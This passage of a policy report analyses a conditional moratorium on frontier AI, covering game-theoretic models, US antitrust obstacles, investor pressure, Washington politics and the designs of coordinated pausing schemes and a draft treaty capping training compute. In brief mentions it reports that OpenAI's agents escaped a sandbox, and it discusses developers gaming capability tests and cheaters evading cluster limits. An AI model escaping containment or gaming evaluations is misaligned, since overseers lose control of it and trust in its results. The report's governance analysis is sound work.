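Most of the other formal work models only two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, treats the race as a contest between two identical sides, though it acknowledges that companies and smaller states may belong in it. Such models probably understate how hard it would be to start a real moratorium.

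### Should a worried developer stop anyway?

The blunt objection to a conditional offer is that people who believe they are building something catastrophic should stop building it. *Smart People Weigh in on Anthropic's AI Pause Proposal* (2026) quotes a post in which David Sacks accused an unnamed laboratory, apparently Anthropic, of warning that self-improving AI could end humanity and then deciding to "race ahead anyway". Anthropic's earlier policy was closer to what such critics want. In the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, co-director Sarah Myers West describes a promise to stop building models if their capabilities outran the company's ability to control them. That promise did not depend on what rivals did, and Anthropic loosened it under competitive pressure.

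These critics dispute the games' payoff of 0 for pausing alone. Someone who thinks causing a disaster is far worse than failing to prevent one might put that payoff at 3, above the 2 for racing together. In the assurance game, pausing would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the condition would have no purpose. The condition makes sense only for a developer that would rather join a dangerous race than stay out while others race.

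Anthropic defends the condition by arguing that a lone stop changes little except who leads. Gan's model of companies mostly supports this. In it, if one of three laboratories cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the others cut theirs only from 50% of their compute to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Applying the same rule to all three would lower it to 6%, so a lone stop achieves only about a quarter of the reduction that a joint one would.

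In the model of countries, a twelve-month pause by the leading country alone cuts the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%, almost as much as a joint pause of the same length, which cuts it to 27%. Acting together helps more with longer pauses, because the leader cannot wait more than a year alone without the follower overtaking it. A two-year joint pause cuts the risk to 7%. These figures assume that the danger ends for everybody once the first country gets through safely. If the follower's project stays dangerous afterwards, the risk is 79% even with a two-year joint pause.

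Fudenberg and Koh also consider a case in which the leader slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival never slows, this lowers the leader's expected profit by about 1.5% compared with racing throughout. If the rival is willing to pace itself once the two are level, the same slowdown leads to lasting safety. But the leader cannot tell beforehand which kind of rival it has.

*What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes that Anthropic stop capabilities work for three months, put everything into safety research, and let outsiders check. The essay argues that this would put heavy pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose leaders have talked of stopping if others did, and that slower rivals could not catch up much in so short a time. A commenter replied that Anthropic could do this only once and that it had very little chance of setting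 off a global pause. Nobody has good evidence about that chance. But the models suggest that a leader can pause alone for a few months without giving up too much of its lead, so competition is a much stronger argument against a long unilateral pause than against a short one.

Critics also complain that a company gives up nothing by making a conditional offer. In June, Fortune (2026) thought a joint pause unlikely, with three of the main laboratories preparing to sell shares. A company that shared this view could have offered to join a pause without expecting ever to have to do it. Lawfare took the offer more seriously, as a market leader saying publicly that it was prepared to halt its most lucrative products. The wording of the offer cannot settle which reading is right, because a company that meant to keep racing would have made the same offer. In an assurance game, an offer matters only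 if it makes rivals more confident, so it has to involve something an insincere company would not do, such as opening its laboratories to inspectors or publishing the terms it would sign. In China, the country whose confidence matters most, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also noted the timing of Anthropic's share filing.

### The veto, and ways around it

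If nobody stops until everybody does, the developer least worried about the danger decides whether anyone stops. It may refuse because it is behind and hopes to catch up, or because it wants something in return for signing, such as chips or access to markets.

One remedy is a pledge that takes effect only when a set number of developers have signed. Signing early is safe because nobody has to stop until enough others have joined. Allowing even one holdout makes the condition much more likely to be met. If eight other developers are each 95% likely to comply, the chance that all eight do is 0.66, while the chance that at least seven do is 0.94.

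A lower threshold keeps one stubborn developer from blocking the pause, but it also tempts selfish developers to stay out. Under a rule of unanimity, a developer that refuses to sign sinks the pause and gets 2, while signing would have brought it 4. If the pause can go ahead without it, the holdout gets 5 in the prisoner's dilemma, so every developer would like to be the one left out. It also matters a great deal which developers stay out. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, addressed this by taking effect only after at least eleven parties, together responsible for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. An AI agreement could use shares of the world's compute instead.

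A moratorium could also begin with a smaller founding group. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines the NATO countries and China as founders, who would press less capable states outside the agreement to join. Finke would let a member withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, a period based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. This provision is meant for cases where an outsider is acquiring the chips to match the founders. Members would not have to abandon the pause at the first sign of trouble, but could still leave before the outsider caught up.

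How long the founding members can pause while others keep developing depends on their lead over the best outside developer. In Gan's model of countries, an outsider six months behind needs a year to overtake a group that has stopped, but only 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the group. Founders that controlled all the large clusters could pause for some time and use that time to recruit others. A group of only American companies would leave out their closest competitors, and Finke estimates that China is about seven months behind.

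Developers could also stop by degrees, cutting their training compute by a tenth at a time and checking on one another before each further cut. If the payoffs divide in the same way, a developer whose rival cheats in one stage loses 0.2 instead of 2. The cheat gains 0.1 in that stage but loses 0.2 in every later one, because its victim stops cooperating. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, complying is then the better choice as long as the chance of another stage is always above one third. This works only if no developer knows which stage is the last. In a known final stage, cheating carries no later penalty, so each side expects the other to cheat. Neither then has a reason to comply in the stage before, and so on back to the first.

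Staging also fails if a developer can win the race by cheating once. This becomes more likely the longer a pause lasts, because a growing stock of chips lets a cheater make the same progress in less time. Later stages would therefore be safer if early ones limited the building of new clusters as well as the use of existing ones.

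## Could companies agree to stop without governments?

The leading American developers could in principle start a moratorium without a treaty or a vote in Congress, and a group that is ahead can pause for some months without losing its lead. But they would be competitors agreeing to limit output, which American antitrust law punishes more severely than almost anything else companies do together.

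### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, are illegal per se, meaning courts condemn them without hearing any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that rivals who coordinate a pause are promising one another not to build or sell new models, so a court could treat the pause as a limit on output and condemn it per se.

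Even under the rule of reason, safety might not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act, because Congress had decided that competition serves the public and judges could not decide otherwise for one industry. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient with AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not party to any sale, but a company's lawyers have to advise it before any court has ruled.

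Making a moratorium conditional adds to the legal risk. Section 1 applies only to agreements, so it doesn't cover a company that stops on its own. "We will stop if you stop" is an offer, and it becomes an agreement once rivals accept it.

Felstead illustrates this with a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. The legal risk is small if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, but large if they all sign a contract to do so. Each could instead sign separately with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. That is easier to defend than a joint contract, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. Commitments, inspections and penalties make a pause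 more stable, but they would also be a plaintiff's best evidence that an agreement existed.

A company that loses a private antitrust suit pays three times the harm. If ten million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a six-month pause makes their subscriptions worth 10% less than they would have been, the harm is $120 million and the damages are $360 million. That is not much for a company that can raise tens of billions of dollars in one funding round. Years of litigation would probably worry the companies more, as would state attorneys general, who can sue regardless of what the federal government decides. Executives might worry about prosecution, since the most serious Sherman Act offences are crimes. Courts also generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts, so if one company resumed training, the others could not sue it for breaking its promise.

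Permission from the US government would not make an agreement legal abroad. The European Union's treaty also bans agreements between companies that limit technical development, with exceptions for some that benefit consumers.

### Guidance, waivers and exemptions

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate safety talks between laboratories, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Such a waiver would let companies discuss a pause but might not let them carry one out. People in this debate often use "waiver", "exemption" and "guidance" interchangeably, although the three measures would protect companies to very different degrees.

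| Measure | Who can grant it | What it would do for a joint pause | Who could still sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Justice Department or Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Tell companies how the agency would judge their plan | States and private plaintiffs |
| Waiver, in the sense of a promise not to enforce | The same agencies | Remove most of the risk of a federal case | States and private plaintiffs |
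| Exemption | Congress | Make an agreement lawful under federal competition law, within set limits | States, unless Congress overrides their laws, and anyone who thinks the companies exceeded the limits |
| Legal duty to stop | Congress | Replace the agreement with an order | Hardly anyone, on competition grounds |

Guidance is the easiest to get. A company can describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter stating whether the department intends to sue. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. The two agencies have also opened an inquiry into new guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and Felstead wants those guidelines to explain when a court should judge a pause under the rule of reason. He thinks a legal duty to stop would be the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

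Antitrust experts seem to prefer guidance too. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked its expert panel whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities needs special protection. Most opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance. One cited a long history of industries setting "anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another doubted that the engineers' case lets agencies weigh safety against competition at all, but still preferred guidance to a statute because guidance is easier to withdraw.

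The Chamber did not publish names or a count, so the answers are a better guide to the range of opinion than to how common each view was. Several experts were confident that existing law can allow "legitimate" or narrowly defined cooperation. Shared testing standards would fit that description much better than a halt by every leading company.

Altman replied to Amodei that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin building confidence in its safety. Miller, a practising lawyer, also sees more room for joint safety work in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* than the argument about waivers suggests. Even if both are right, a moratorium would be no more lawful, because it would limit what companies produce, while sharing test methods or admitting outside evaluators need not.

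Altman's idea of pacing is also easier to defend legally than a joint stop. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, quote him as saying that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" because monitoring and safety work take resources. A company can slow down to complete its own safety checks without making an agreement with anyone, but it has a legal problem if it slows down because its rivals have promised to do the same.

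### The lawsuit of 18 September

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI. They filed in the federal court for the Northern District of California and want to represent all paying US subscribers. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement in public (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

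*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the exchange took nine hours. Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m., Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct at 7 p.m. The plaintiffs in the antitrust lawsuit say that the companies agreed through this exchange to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and that the coordination began with the staff statement in July. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the injury they claim is a fall in the value of a subscription.

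The plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing privately to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation or even an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if self-serving agreements between the companies control its safety. The plaintiffs say they fear the technology too, but they trust competition and public rules more than they trust the companies.

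Proving an agreement will be difficult. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must contain facts that suggest an agreement, and similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed an idea, but none named a model, a date or a limit in the posts that Berkowitz quotes. However, competitors can make an illegal agreement without writing it down, and these executives answered one another within hours. The subscribers must also show that they lost something, which is hard while the companies keep releasing better models.

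The case appears to be at an early stage, and no ruling had been reported by early December. If the court dismisses it because the companies never agreed on anything definite, that would not protect a real moratorium, because a moratorium would have to name the parties, the banned work and the date.

### The money at stake

Investors would still have to accept a lawful pause. In late May Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, and on 1 June it filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Karpf notes that the company was advertising a total market of $30 trillion but had managed only two consecutive profitable quarters. Investors who bought at the $965 billion valuation were paying mostly for what future models might earn.

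OpenAI has put off its own share sale, so it is under less pressure from the stock market for now, but it still has private investors to satisfy.

Directors' duties to shareholders are a smaller obstacle than people often suppose. American courts rarely overrule a reasoned business decision, and directors could argue that a pause protected the company from causing a disaster that would also ruin it. Anthropic's directors have more freedom because it is a public benefit corporation, which requires them to weigh a stated public purpose against profit. But investors can put pressure on a company without going to court, by selling their shares or refusing to fund the next round. They could also sue a company that had agreed to pause without telling them.

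A long pause would be expensive because companies commit to data centre sites, power and chips well before they train the models that will use them. Axios called this build-out the most expensive infrastructure bet in history and estimated in July that about 40% of the stock market was tied to AI. The same shares accounted for a record third of American wealth, so a sharp fall in their price would hurt many people outside the AI industry.

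If each chip in a 100,000-chip cluster, together with its share of the building, costs $50,000 and lasts five years, the cluster loses about $83 million in value every month, whether or not it is used for training. A ban on frontier training wouldn't have to leave the cluster idle, since the chips can serve customers or train smaller models, as OpenAI's did in August. The company would lose more on its next cluster, which it has promised to pay for and would no longer need so soon. A company whose new cluster opens in spring would therefore want the ban to end on a different date than a company whose cluster is already running.

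A short slowdown costs much less. Berkowitz suggests that the choice may be between "historic riches and slightly less historic riches". A joint halt could be profitable for a time, because each company could keep selling its current model without paying to develop the next one. Agreements to limit output are suspect under competition law for this reason, and it gives critics grounds to distrust companies that propose a halt.

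### The charge of self-interest

On the evening Amodei's September essay came out, David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. "If you don't," he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture is when an industry bends the rules meant to restrain it so that they protect it from competition. In June, according to Fudan University, Sacks had argued that Anthropic was using talk of danger to bring about rules that would suppress cheaper open-source competitors.

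The Fudan researchers focus on the share sale. Anthropic called for a pause option three days after filing, and the figures it published as evidence of danger also showed investors how capable its models were. It released new models five days after the call. Amodei had not signed the 2023 letter, which came out when his company was much smaller. The researchers also report that analysts expect a pause to make it harder for new companies to enter the market, which would prolong Anthropic's advantage. Researchers at a Chinese university have their own reasons to be wary of a proposal from a leading American company, but people elsewhere have made similar objections. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026)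 calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic was raising money or preparing to sell shares from May to November, so almost any statement it made then would have been close to a financial event. As for the 2023 letter, Amodei has explained that he saw little use in a pause with that year's models. He was still pursuing the subject eleven days after the shares were listed, when he asked Congress for limits on the speed of AI development that would bind his own company.

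Anthropic has also partly met Sacks's challenge by delaying its next model and admitting evaluators without waiting for a law. Amodei writes that the company has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Sceptics can answer that a six-week delay does little harm to a market leader.

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but says that it conflicts with his company's interests and that nobody should rely on the industry to restrain itself. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Karpf responds that banks listen to supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties, and Anthropic's evaluators have no such force behind them. This is an argument for public regulation, which Amodei now also asks for.

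Whether a measure protects the leading companies depends on its design as well as on who proposes it. A requirement to admit evaluators would burden Anthropic at least as much as its competitors. A freeze on all training above the current level would keep Anthropic among the leading companies, even if its motives were entirely good.

### The politics in Washington

President Trump has rejected calls to limit AI and described such efforts as part of a "conspiracy". Huamani reports that Trump asked why the industry's leaders would want regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". On 19 September he said he would form an AI task force and appoint an "AI czar", but gave little detail. He has since agreed with Xi Jinping on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the accord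 it signed with the companies legally binding, though the accord does not limit the speed of development.

The White House's science adviser told the laboratories that they are free to stop if they think their products are dangerous, according to *Everyone in AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody stopping* (2026). Each company can stop on its own, but the administration opposes letting companies agree to stop together, which is what a company needs if it will stop only when its competitors do. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, had already doubted the companies' sincerity in asking for more regulation and for exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's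 Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

Congress has come closer to authorising some coordination. Senators had at one stage secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The companies were still asking for an exemption in October, so the provision evidently hadn't given them what they wanted. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator hostile to the large technology companies, said there was "no world" in which he would let them collaborate outside the antitrust laws.

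Senator Bernie Sanders wants to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Such a law would remove most of the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying Congress rather than agreeing with one another. It would also stop American companies whether or not Chinese companies did, unless Congress made that a condition. Several Democratic leaders and candidates called for sweeping regulation before the November elections, while most Republicans sided with Trump. An antitrust exemption has fewer likely supporters than either position, because people who want strict rules don't trust the companies to write them, and people who want few rules see an exemption as protection for the largest companies.

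### What companies can do alone

A single company can delay a model or stop after an accident without anyone's permission. Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had escaped a sandbox again. Companies can probably also share safety research, pay for work on verification and develop common tests through a standards body, as one of the Chamber's experts suggested.

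Each company could also publish its own rule for stopping, based on a test result and not on what its rivals do. It might promise, for example, to stop training any model that can carry out a given share of the company's research unaided. If several companies independently adopted the same test, they might stop at about the same time without having promised one another anything. The decisions would have to be independent, because if an auditor carried assurances from one company to the next, a plaintiff could argue that they had agreed through a go-between. Each company would also have to stop when its own model reached the limit, even if its competitors had no such rule, so this would work only for companies willing to stop without requiring every major developer to do the same.

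Companies that will stop only if every major developer stops need a government. They cannot safely exchange promises to stop without an antitrust exemption, or at least strong assurances from the agencies, and even those assurances would leave them open to private suits. They also cannot compel a company that refuses to join. Congress could solve both problems within the United States by ordering every developer above a set size to stop, and could suspend the order if foreign developers kept going. Someone would have to define the size threshold, the banned work and the evidence needed to lift the order.

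## What would the agreement ban, and when would it start and end?

Two published designs set these terms very differently. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023) proposed the scheme already mentioned, in which developers pause work on similar models when one model fails a test. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would ban large training runs from the day it took effect, possibly for decades. Neither design is quite a conditional moratorium, but drafting them raised most of the same problems.

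### A pause that starts with a failed test

Alaga and Schuett's scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software or helping to design a biological weapon.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
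4. The developer isolates the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes when the model meets a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the threshold that started the pause.

Developers would also restrict customers' access to similar models already in use. They could not restrict access to an open-weight model, so participants would have to keep the weights of their frontier models private.

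The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who can make a developer stop.

| Version | What binds developers | Who checks | Who lets work resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | The public, helped by whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among developers | The other developers | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with one auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
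| Required pausing | Law | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett think the mutual auditor is the best realistic option for now, but want governments to eventually require pauses by law. A company bound only by contract could pay the penalty instead of pausing.

They don't say what result counts as a failure, or how alike two models must be to count as similar, though they suggest comparing architecture, size, training data and compute. Leading models resemble one another in most of these respects, so a broad definition of similarity would stop all frontier development whenever one company's model failed. Rivals could get around a narrow definition by making small changes to their models.

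Developers might also manipulate the tests. A developer that is behind might welcome a failure because it would gain time to catch up, and the leader might deliberately cause one to hold its rivals back. A developer that wants to pass could train its model on the kinds of questions it expects. Secret questions and long tests involving people make this harder, and whistleblowers might expose a company that rigged its results.

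### A treaty that caps training

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but propose compute thresholds instead. Each country would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training (further training after a model's initial pre-training) above 10^23 FLOP. All new training of models that predate the treaty would count as post-training.

A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would hand over its code and an estimate of the compute, and give officials supervised access to its data. The run could begin only after on-site American and Chinese inspectors had approved it in writing, and it could use only methods on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. The treaty's technical body could exempt work it judged safe, such as medical tools or self-driving cars, even if it used more than 10^24 FLOP.

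The ban is strict enough that between 50 and 100 models had exceeded its limit by mid-2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that the drafters considered near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the trillion-weight example at the start of this report takes sixty times the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, of which only four, including this one, set a numerical limit on training compute. Of the other three, one bans runs above 10^25 FLOP and two ban runs above 10^27. PauseAI would also restrict any model with more than 10^12 weights, however little compute it took to train.

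The treaty's chip rules are meant to make the training limits enforceable. Within 120 days, countries would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared, monitored sites. An H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs about 10^15 operations a second. Owners could keep their chips and run existing models on them, but would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Officials would track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

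The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could admit other members later. The council would act only by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. The head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

### From a FLOP limit to a chip limit

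To see how the training and chip limits are related, suppose each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and does useful work 40% of the time. It performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so a run of 10^24 FLOP needs 2.5 billion chip-seconds. On 100,000 chips this takes 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours. The table gives the times for the treaty's three thresholds.

| Cluster | 10^22 FLOP (approval needed) | 10^23 FLOP (post-training ban) | 10^24 FLOP (training ban) |
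|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours |
| 1,000 chips | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 16 chips | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |

Clusters of 16 chips can go unmonitored because they are too slow to be worth using for a banned pre-training run. A cheater with 1,000 chips would need only a month. At that rate, 16 chips would take about five years, and a limit of about 40 chips would be enough to make a run on any unmonitored cluster take at least two years. The treaty's estimate for 16 chips is two years, not five, because it is based on 50% use and a less precise kind of arithmetic that roughly doubles the chips' speed. The limit was eight chips in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher 2025), a talk on an earlier draft. Choosing the limit is a judgement, since a lower one stops more cheating but adds many more small owners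 to find and inspect.

A rule on cluster size must also define a cluster, because 63 linked groups of 16 chips could finish the run in a month. The draft therefore counts chips as one cluster if they share a site, are connected by fast enough links, or are used together on a job. It also forbids owners from moving chips to stay below the threshold.

The 16-chip line gives much less protection against illegal post-training. An undeclared cluster could reach the post-training limit in six months, or in about ten weeks on the drafters' assumptions. Limiting the size of undeclared clusters also does nothing to constrain a declared site with 100,000 chips. Such a site could break the training ban within a day, so someone has to monitor continuously what its chips are doing.

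The FLOP limit therefore determines how much inspection the agreement needs. If the limit were 10^27 FLOP, a cluster of 16,000 chips would take five years to reach it, and inspectors could ignore smaller clusters. But developers could then legally train models with a thousand times as much compute as the draft treaty allows.

### What a training limit misses

Barnett, who helped draft the treaty, explains in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a limit on training works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters to train and the models people can train below the limit stay harmless. Developers can make existing models more dangerous, or reduce the compute needed for new ones, without doing a banned pre-training run.

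Post-training is the easiest of these gaps to close, since compute distinguishes ordinary work from frontier work fairly well. A bank that adapts a model with 70 billion weights to its own documents, using a billion tokens, needs about 4 × 10^20 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, which is 4% of the amount that would require approval. But in reinforcement learning, much of the compute goes to producing attempts for the grader to score. A developer could produce those attempts separately, call the work inference and leave it out of the total. It could also train one model in many small steps, each within the limit, so the agreement should count all the training a model receives.

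Limiting computation when a model is used is much harder. A model can often solve harder problems without any change to its weights by spending longer on them, trying many approaches and checking its own work. The draft lets people keep running existing models for as long as they like. A limit would affect a hospital using a model to study a rare disease as much as a laboratory looking for a better training method. Barnett suggests that inspectors could allow only approved models, or look for prohibited uses. A list of approved models would be easy to define, and most customers would hardly notice it, but it wouldn't stop people from getting more out of an approved model by running it for longer, though very heavy use might require large clusters that inspectors already monitor.

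Algorithm research lets developers reach a given level of capability with less compute. Barnett collects estimates that it cuts the compute needed by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At that pace, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 2 to 8 during a six-month pause. Over five years, it would fall by a factor of 243 even at the slowest rate. A short moratorium could do without limits on research, but Barnett concludes that governments would need some if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months.

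Scher and colleagues would restrict research on better general training methods, on training across many small sites, on AI that doesn't use machine learning, and on more efficient AI chips. Officials would monitor some of this research and ban the rest, and nobody could publish, fund or teach the banned part. Applied research in fields such as medicine and climate science would stay legal. The boundary is hard to draw because a faster way to train a protein model may also train a chatbot faster. Taken literally, the rule on AI without machine learning would cover a professor's work on automated logic. The drafters admit that their definition of AI may be too broad, since it could include spellcheckers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such limits but takes no position on which research to restrict.

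PauseAI suggests limiting the publication of more efficient methods without banning the research. This would interfere less with science than a ban would, and it would slow the spread of new methods to other developers. But a company could keep improving its own methods in secret, and outsiders would know less about its progress.

Automated AI research is the gap in the treaty that has grown most since it appeared. The treaty concentrates on preventing new training, on the reasoning that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to advance superintelligence much through use alone. OpenAI's agents now complete many of the company's shorter research tasks unaided. Barnett argues that once models can do enough of this research, governments must control their use as well as the training of new ones. Controlling use would be far harder, because a model that took 10,000 chips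 or more to train may run on a handful. Deleting the model would not be enough either, because its developer could not prove that no copies remained.

A ban on AI that helps with AI research would be hard to define, because fixing a bug in an online shop and fixing one in a training program are similar work. Restricting where companies use these models would be more practical. Frontier developers could promise not to use AI agents on their own training code and experiments, without restricting their customers' use. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a mild version of this. Evaluators inside a few companies could check such a promise, but it would not cover outsiders who did the same research with a rented model.

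### When should the stop begin?

A fixed starting date is the easiest rule to understand and the hardest to manipulate. Scher and colleagues favour stopping early because nobody can tell which training run will produce a dangerous model. In his talk, Scher compared AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. Stopping early also avoids the problem of controlling a dangerous model after someone has built it. But if the date is far off, developers have a strong incentive to finish their largest training runs first. Barnett also warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips.

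With a capability test, developers stop only when there is specific evidence of danger, which should be easier to accept. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% thought laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Safety researchers would also have a more advanced model to study during the pause. But the dangerous model would already exist, and somebody could steal it or use it secretly. Testing at intervals during training would reduce this risk if the tests detected the danger in an unfinished model.

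An incident could also trigger the stop. Accidents often persuade people when forecasts don't, and OpenAI's training pauses this year followed escapes from its test environments. But this trigger would work only after at least one accident, and the first might be very bad. The parties would also have to agree on how serious an incident must be and whether the AI or its user was responsible.

An agreement can combine these triggers. Gan describes the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. The group now thinks AI could replace the best human research teams in 2027, so waiting until 2029 to make the agreement looks risky. The parties could instead set an early date for registering chips and admitting inspectors, since these steps take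 time and cost relatively little, and use a capability test to trigger the halt.

### When should it end?

Finke examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty because it had achieved its purpose. Their terms on ending mostly cover time limits and countries that want to leave. The parties to an AI moratorium would care much more about its end, since they would be giving up something they expect to be valuable.

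A fixed end date is easy to check, but AI may be no safer by then. Developers that expected the restrictions to lapse would prepare to resume at full speed. Cheating would also become more tempting as the date approached.

A safety standard addresses the danger directly but is much harder to write. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until alignment research has had years of success, experts agree that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse are in place, and there is an internationally monitored project to build superintelligence. Reasonable people could disagree for decades about whether developers had met these conditions. PauseAI also requires democratic control, which can't be established by laboratory tests.

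A narrower standard can give false reassurance. Finke describes a trial in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test problems. When the challenge opened to the public, several people did within five days. A safety standard would therefore have to specify who tests a model and for how long, as well as the score it needs.

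The parties could instead vote on when to stop, but then it matters a great deal what happens if they disagree. Scher and colleagues' treaty has no end date, and the United States and China must both agree to loosen it permanently, so either could keep the ban in place. Finke proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for resuming development. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it, so a country that wanted the restrictions to lapse could refuse to extend them. Governments that fear superintelligence will prefer Scher and colleagues' arrangement, while those that fear being trapped in a bad agreement will prefer Finke's.

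### Who decides that someone has cheated?

Unlike Anthropic's offer, the treaty requires countries to keep obeying the rules even if another country breaks them, and they are supposed to stop the offender. A country may withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but it must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, remove or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A country leaving because a rival had cheated would therefore have to give up this hardware first. Drafters of a conditional moratorium would have to replace this term with one that lets the complying parties resume development if another party cheats.

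They would also need a credible way to judge complaints. Under the treaty, an accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If that does not settle the matter, the complaint goes to the Executive Council. But the council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself or an inspection of a suspicious site. The drafters expect both countries to gather their own intelligence, and they permit any party to act on credible evidence in extreme cases, so in practice each superpower would judge the other's compliance.

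An independent panel on which the accused had no vote would be fairer. It could also distinguish a bookkeeping error from a secret training run, since otherwise a minor violation could release everyone from the moratorium. A late chip register might lead to extra inspections, while an illegal run could allow the other parties to resume training up to the level the cheater had reached. The panel would have to work quickly, because a cluster of 100,000 chips can do a great deal of training in the five days the draft allows for an explanation.

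### Would progress jump when the stop ended?

Critics of temporary stops worry that chips and ideas would accumulate during a pause, and that AI would improve suddenly when the pause ended. People in the field call this an overhang, which AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines as the extent to which leading laboratories could quickly increase their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and were allowed to. A crucial question is whether progress would resume at its old rate or catch up with where it would have been without the pause.

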